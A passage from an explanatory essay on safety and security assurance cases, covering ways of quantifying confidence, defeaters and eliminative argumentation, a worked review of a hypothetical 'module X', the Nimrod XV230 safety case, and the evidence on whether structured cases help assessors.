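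Bloomfield and Rushby's method does better on another of the counterexamples. In a method by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that a system is safe was 89.5 per cent when confidence that the list of hazards was complete was 85 per cent. Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list's completeness to 0.1 per cent, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side-claim that the list is complete, so a list that is almost certainly incomplete would reduce confidence in safety to almost nothing.

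### The case for judgement without numbers

Graydon and Holloway also object more generally that hardly anyone has tested whether such methods work. They found some empirical support for two of the twelve. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged short arguments on a five-point scale. The calculated judgements differed from the students' by about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they repeated the task, which is encouraging. But the researchers had used the same data to adjust the method, and the papers do not explain how they allowed for this. In the other study, 21 safety experts gave their opinions after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but these opinions do not show that it is accurate.

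Another weakness is that the inputs come from experts' judgement, because no reliable source records how strongly a clean review or a staff certificate supports a given claim. Barrett and colleagues try to make such judgements reproducible by having language models act as a panel of experts. However, Graydon and Holloway note that a method that always answers "medium" would be perfectly reproducible but would measure nothing. They want researchers to also test whether different but equally good arguments for one system receive similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents.

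A number may also persuade people more than it should. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers were seriously concerned about how the seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk. If a reviewer writes "confidence 68 per cent" instead of "we have no evidence about the image library", the buyer has nothing to act on.

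Another drawback of these methods is the extra effort they require, which varies by method. Diemert and Weber estimate that one method, Certus, takes less effort on average than Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory, although its worst case is more complex.

People can interpret verbal ratings differently, though. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials disagreed about what "fair chance" meant, and this contributed to the failure. Two reviewers who both call the evidence for module X "strong" may mean 70 and 99 per cent and never discover that they disagree. Graydon and Holloway argue that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a method, and that none of the twelve methods had enough evidence behind it to help decide whether a critical system should enter service. They do not show that unaided judgement is more accurate than calculation.

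They also complain that most of the methods do not explain what to do with the result. Bloomfield and Rushby describe one use, which combines the risk if the argument is right with the risk if it is wrong:

$$\text{risk} = \text{confidence} \times \text{risk if right} + \text{doubt} \times \text{risk if wrong}$$

Suppose the yearly chance of a serious breach is 0.1 per cent if the case for a system is right and 20 per cent if it is wrong. If we are 95 per cent confident that the case is right, the overall chance is about 1.1 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong. Reducing the 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would only lower the overall chance to about 1.0 per cent. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent would lower it to 0.3 per cent.

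Numbers are easiest to defend when the assessor uses them to compare options. Guiochet and colleagues recommend varying one input at a time to find the weak points of an argument. For module X, the confidences were 90 per cent in the team's code, 80 in the library and 95 in the calls between them, and their product was 68 per cent. Raising the confidence in the team's code to 99 per cent would increase the product to 75. The same change would increase it to 71 for the calls and 85 for the library. The library remains the best place to spend money as long as it is the weakest of the three, even if all the figures are several points out. Accepting module X because its score exceeded some threshold would require much more accurate figures, and at present nobody knows how to check them.

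## Reviewing a finished case

The developer of module X has finished his case for version 1.4. A company that runs a photo-sharing service wants to use the module and has asked the assessor whether it can rely on the case. She could check only that every claim has a document attached and that every document is signed. A consultant told the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors of railway safety cases did much the same. He thought they chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate (cited in Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

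A more useful review answers six questions:

1. Is the claim the one the decision needs?
2. Does each step follow?
3. What would defeat the claim, or a step towards it?
4. What evidence did people look for and not find?
5. Which single item, if removed, would bring the case down?
6. What remains in doubt, and who accepts it?

This order saves work, because checking the evidence for the wrong claim is pointless, and a doubt has to be written down before anyone can accept it.

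### The claim and the steps

The top claim is that version 1.4 of module X contains none of the listed coding defects, but the company wants to know whether strangers will be able to see its customers' private photos. Even if the claim is true, the company might store the photos in a folder that anyone can open, or an employee might give his password to a fraudster. The claim can therefore be only one subclaim in the company's own case. The assessor should write down what the company has to decide before she opens the developer's file, because afterwards she could easily judge the developer's claim instead.

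*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates validity from soundness. An argument is valid if the top claim must be true whenever everything the argument rests on is true. In the paper's method, checking validity is mainly a matter of checking the diagram. All the parts must connect, there must be one top claim, and every branch must end in evidence, a stated assumption, a separate case or a doubt that somebody has accepted. Software can do most of this. An argument is sound if it is valid and everything it rests on is true, and checking that takes judgement.

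Their rule for a single step is that the subclaims and the side-claim together must guarantee the larger claim. If they only suggest it, either the step is wrong or something is missing. Dividing module X by component passes, because if all three subclaims are true and version 1.4 contains nothing else, the top claim must be true.

The step from the certificates and the three searches to the claim about the team's own code does not pass, because a defect could escape every search. The developer could add a side-claim that the searches together find every listed defect, but any shared blind spot would make it false. The side-claim would give the assessor a definite statement to question, though it wouldn't strengthen the evidence. The developer could instead leave the step as it is and judge how probable it makes the conclusion, but Rushby wrote in 2015 that there was no satisfactory or generally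 agreed way to assess such steps.

### Defeaters and eliminative argumentation

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an item of evidence or a step of reasoning might be wrong. An example is "the scan skipped the files that read images", because somebody can find out whether it is true. An objection like "software always has bugs" is too general to be useful, since no check could answer it.

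*Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim itself cannot be true, such as a known buffer overflow in version 1.4. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, for example that someone had switched off half the scanner's rules. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the scan may have run perfectly, but with a tool that has no rule for the relevant defect.

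Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, use defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, to explain how much confidence a case deserves. In their approach, now usually called eliminative argumentation, evidence supports a claim indirectly, by removing these doubts. The developer lists the defeaters, and confidence grows as they are eliminated. A second clean scan with the same tool and settings therefore adds almost no confidence, because the same doubts remain.

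However, the share of doubts removed is a poor measure of confidence. A developer who lists three easy doubts and removes them all scores 100%, while one who lists 30 and removes 27 scores 90% but may know far more about his product. Thinking of a new doubt also lowers the score, even though the product hasn't changed. The assessor should therefore write her own list before she reads the developer's, and should weigh the doubts instead of counting them.

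Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, uses defeaters differently. The main argument supports the claim directly, and anyone who doubts part of it attaches a defeater to that part. According to *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), developers can expand a defeater into a small case that confirms or refutes the doubt, and that case can have defeaters too. They can keep refuted defeaters on file so that the next assessor does not have to raise the same doubts.

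### Two steps of the module X case

The assessor chooses two steps to attack: the inference from the new penetration test to the subclaim that hostile input from the network exposes no defect, and the division of the top claim into three components. All the results in the table are invented.

| Step | Reason for doubt | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The testers again left crashes out of their report | Read the full test log | No crashes. Doubt removed. |
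| Penetration test | The testers tried too few kinds of malformed input | Plant ten defects in a copy of the module and repeat the test | The test exposes five. Doubt reduced. |
| Penetration test | The cause of the two old crashes is still in version 1.4 | Send the same inputs to version 1.4 | One input is now harmless, because a programmer had corrected the faulty length check. The testers did not keep the other. Half the doubt remains. |
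| Division by component | The product on sale differs from the code that people examined | Build the product again from that code and compare the two | Identical. Doubt removed. |
| Division by component | Version 1.4 contains something besides the three components | List every file that goes into the build | The build also adds a small compression library, which nobody has examined. Doubt confirmed. |

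The compression library makes the side-claim false, so the top claim no longer follows from the three original subclaims, however good their evidence is. The developer has to add a fourth subclaim. A build log would have shown him the library when he first divided the claim, but the original documents covered only parts he already knew about.

The remaining crash also deserves close attention, although it occupies only one row. In the earlier calculation, two unexplained crashes reduced the assessor's confidence from 95 to 71 per cent. If nobody can recover the second input, she can ask an engineer to examine the code that handled such messages in version 1.1 and look for similar mistakes elsewhere.

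### Missing evidence and single supports

The fourth question is about searches that failed or went unreported. The assessor asks what happened to every planned test, including any the developer cancelled. She also asks where a defect would have left traces and whether anyone looked there. Customers may have complained about crashes, the supplier of the image library may have published warnings, and the programmers may have a private list of code they dislike. Talking to the people who maintain the module can reveal more than another formal report. For the same reason, Haddon-Cave recommends that front-line operators and maintainers play a major part in preparing military safety cases.

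To answer the fifth question, she removes one item at a time and recalculates her confidence. She started from even odds, and the four items raised her confidence to 95 per cent, leaving aside the crashes and the compression library. The case does not depend on any single item, because her confidence would still be 94 per cent without the certificates, 91 without the penetration test, 89 without the code review and 86 without the scan.

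As well as documents, she should remove the tools and side-claims that the case relies on. Suppose the reviewers again started from the scanning tool's warnings. If the tool turns out to be faulty, she may have to discard both the scan and the review, which would lower her confidence to 71 per cent. The side-claim that the three components make up the whole module is even more important, because without it nothing supports the top claim. A case can reasonably depend on one excellent proof, but the assessor should then spend most of her time on that proof.

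### Accepting what remains

An assessor could go on raising doubts for ever, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stopping point, which they call indefeasibility. A case reaches it when the argument is so compelling, and every credible objection has been considered and answered so thoroughly, that the assessor is confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. She must have identified any doubts that remain. They admit that this standard is very demanding.

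Unknown attacks make the standard even harder to meet. Nobody can list attacks that haven't been imagined yet, but it is credible that someone will invent one. So a claim that module X can withstand every possible attack cannot honestly meet the standard. A claim that it withstands every attack in a published catalogue might, but attackers can also use attacks that aren't in the catalogue.

Two other kinds of claim have a better chance of being supported. The first describes what the module can do, whatever its input. For example, a proof that no input makes module X write outside its reserved memory also covers inputs that nobody has thought of. An assessor can examine the remaining doubts, which are about the proof, the compiler and the hardware. The second kind states a limit on the damage an attack could do. If the service held only photos that customers had already made public, a new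 way of copying them would hardly affect the decision to use module X.

Whether a doubt matters depends on the decision, so the person who makes the decision has to accept the doubt. The developer can't accept a risk to the company's customers on the company's behalf. The assessor should list each remaining doubt with what could happen if it proves justified, the name of the manager who accepts it and a date to review it. For module X, the list would include the second crash and the kinds of defect that the penetration test tends to miss.

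The manager can approve a limited launch first. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that when a new type of aircraft enters service, the assurance only has to cover the first few months and the first few aircraft, and experience from this period can then support wider use. The photo company could similarly start with a thousand customers. This works less well for security than for safety, because an attacker may ignore a small service until it holds enough photos to be worth attacking.

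### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and had no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent investigation that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

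The Nimrod had a safety case whose conclusion was that the aircraft was safe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The case cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the support for that conclusion. BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot pipe, was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ approved the work without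 reading any of the company's reports. The ministry's team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that the explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have been graded higher.

The people who prepared the case also overlooked warnings. The RAF confirmed to FlightGlobal that flight tests of another version of the Nimrod had identified the same risk in the mid-1980s, but nobody altered XV230's fleet. In November 2004, while they were still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod. The case did not address the lack of fire suppression around the pipe.

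Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was a null result, and the earlier years were weak evidence about the danger from H73 in 2006, because engineers fitted the permanent in-flight refuelling equipment only in about 1989 and the RAF began to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s.

An assessor who asked what remained in doubt would have found the open hazards by reading the reports. That might not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team did consider H73 and misjudged it. The assessor would also have had to ask what evidence could show that H73's rating was wrong, such as the flight tests of the 1980s. Haddon-Cave knew the aircraft had been lost, which makes warnings easier to recognise, but an assessor could have seen at the time that 40 per cent of the hazards were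 open.

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep using safety cases, but to write their own, make them short and rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would examine risks instead of assuming safety. By December 2009 the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, 2009). A later manual, the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that uses the Nimrod as an example. Neither the ministry's acceptance nor the manual is evidence that later cases were better.

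### Does arguing for a conclusion mislead people?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and notice evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that safety cases encourage it, because the author's job is to argue that the system is safe. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this as one of four common criticisms of the method. Leveson also objects that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting it, when the regulator should be their adversary, according to Andrew Rae's summary of her view in *NYTimes* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers.

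This is plausible because a reader who works through the argument branch by branch checks whether each branch is sound, but nothing prompts her to think of missing branches. Haddon-Cave had the same worry and called military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies". *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

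Some engineers reply that the problem is not specific to safety cases. In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin asked why the engineers who assess civil aircraft do not suffer badly from confirmation bias if it is such a big problem. A contributor to a related exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems of approval. He saw no difference in how assessors approached them, and no systematic bias. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements, and someone who shares a bias will find it hard to notice. But the comparison is fair, because a manufacturer completing a checklist also wants to pass.

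Another reply is to accept the objection and change the author's task. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX gives its own account of adopting eliminative argumentation, which asks the engineer to record every doubt she has about the system and to argue that it is unsafe. Any wish to prove herself right then helps her find faults. An engineer whose bonus depends on the release date may still choose doubts she knows how to answer, so it is safer to give the task to somebody with nothing to gain from approval.

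Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, also takes the criticism seriously and thinks a better process will help more than new notations or tools. His method concentrates on risk and looks for ways the system may be unsafe. Rushby treats countering the bias as one of the two main problems in evaluating a case. All of this depends on having people who can do it, and Haddon-Cave cites a warning by Tim Kelly, a safety case specialist, that organisations too often lack anyone with the skill to challenge a case.

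Leveson's objection is therefore strong when only a case's supporters have examined it, and weaker when a capable opponent has tried to break it. Experiments are needed to measure how much such an opponent improves the result.

### Evidence that structured cases help

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) ask in *Safety Cases* whether safety activities work and are worth their cost, and they regard the question as mostly unanswered. They observe that supporters of safety cases have relied on theories of argument such as Toulmin's and on plausible common-sense reasons.

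The research on security cases has a similar weakness. Mohamad and colleagues searched three databases in January 2019 and narrowed 8,440 results to the 51 papers they reviewed. They sorted the ways researchers had tested their proposals into experiments, which vary one thing and measure the effect, case studies in industry, and worked examples in a research setting. They concluded that validation was still lacking. Only 12 of the papers had an author from industry. Six papers recommended security cases because the approach had proved itself in safety, a stronger claim than Habli and colleagues would accept. The review does not cover work published after the search.

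Accident records do not settle the matter either. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell sharply after safety cases became compulsory, but other things changed too. Airborne software has an excellent record without safety cases. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, although some had resulted from faulty requirements. The industry's standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software but does not state the argument for them. Rushby suspects that the committee that wrote them had a sound argument in mind. Aircraft makers and oil companies differ too much for their records to show which method of assurance is better.

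Buyers most need to know whether assessors make better decisions with a structured case than with the same documents in a folder, but the evidence is thinnest on this question. To test it directly, researchers could plant a serious gap in a file like module X's, give half the assessors the folder and the other half the structured case, and count how many in each group notice the gap. They would also need a file without a gap, to check that the structured case does not make assessors reject everything.

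Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If half the assessors with the folder noticed the gap and 70 per cent of those with the structured case did, researchers would need about 90 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few companies have that many security assessors, so several would have to cooperate. A third group could receive the structured case with instructions to attack it, which would also test the replies to Leveson.

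### Security cases for cars

Car makers can't wait for such experiments before using security cases, because the road-vehicle standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires a case for a vehicle's cybersecurity. They already write safety cases under an older standard. Mohamad (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems*, set out to help manufacturers decide whether a product is secure enough to release.

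His industrial partners examined regulations, standards and guides to good practice in the European Union, the United States and China. They found 13 documents that required a security case, explicitly or implicitly, or whose requirements a case would help to meet. The research also identified 13 ways a car company could use security cases, at every stage of a product's life. The companies needed some assurance that the cases were good, which the published methods did not provide.

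Mohamad and his colleagues therefore developed a method called CASCADE, which divides the claim by asset and builds checks on the quality of the argument and evidence into the case. An evaluation with help from security experts at one large car manufacturer found that CASCADE suited the company's way of working and could probably handle its large, complex products. Mohamad reports that a later study at a medical device manufacturer found 17 uses for security cases, but concluded that the company would need a new role and new guidelines for design reviews and releases.

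These studies are good evidence that companies can fit security cases into their work. Because the evaluations covered only whether the method was suitable, they don't show whether the cases lead to better release decisions or to cars that are harder to attack. Mohamad, who conducted the evaluation at the car manufacturer, had also helped to design the method.

Cars make several of the assessor's questions harder to answer. A modern car contains software from many suppliers, so the manufacturer's case may depend on subclaims about code that its own engineers cannot read, much as module X depended on the image library. Companies may also write cases only because the standard requires them. Compliance was the most common motive in the papers Mohamad and colleagues reviewed, and Haddon-Cave lists cases written only for compliance among the faults he found in the armed forces. A manufacturer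 can reduce this risk by giving the case to the manager who decides on the release and having her sign for each remaining doubt.
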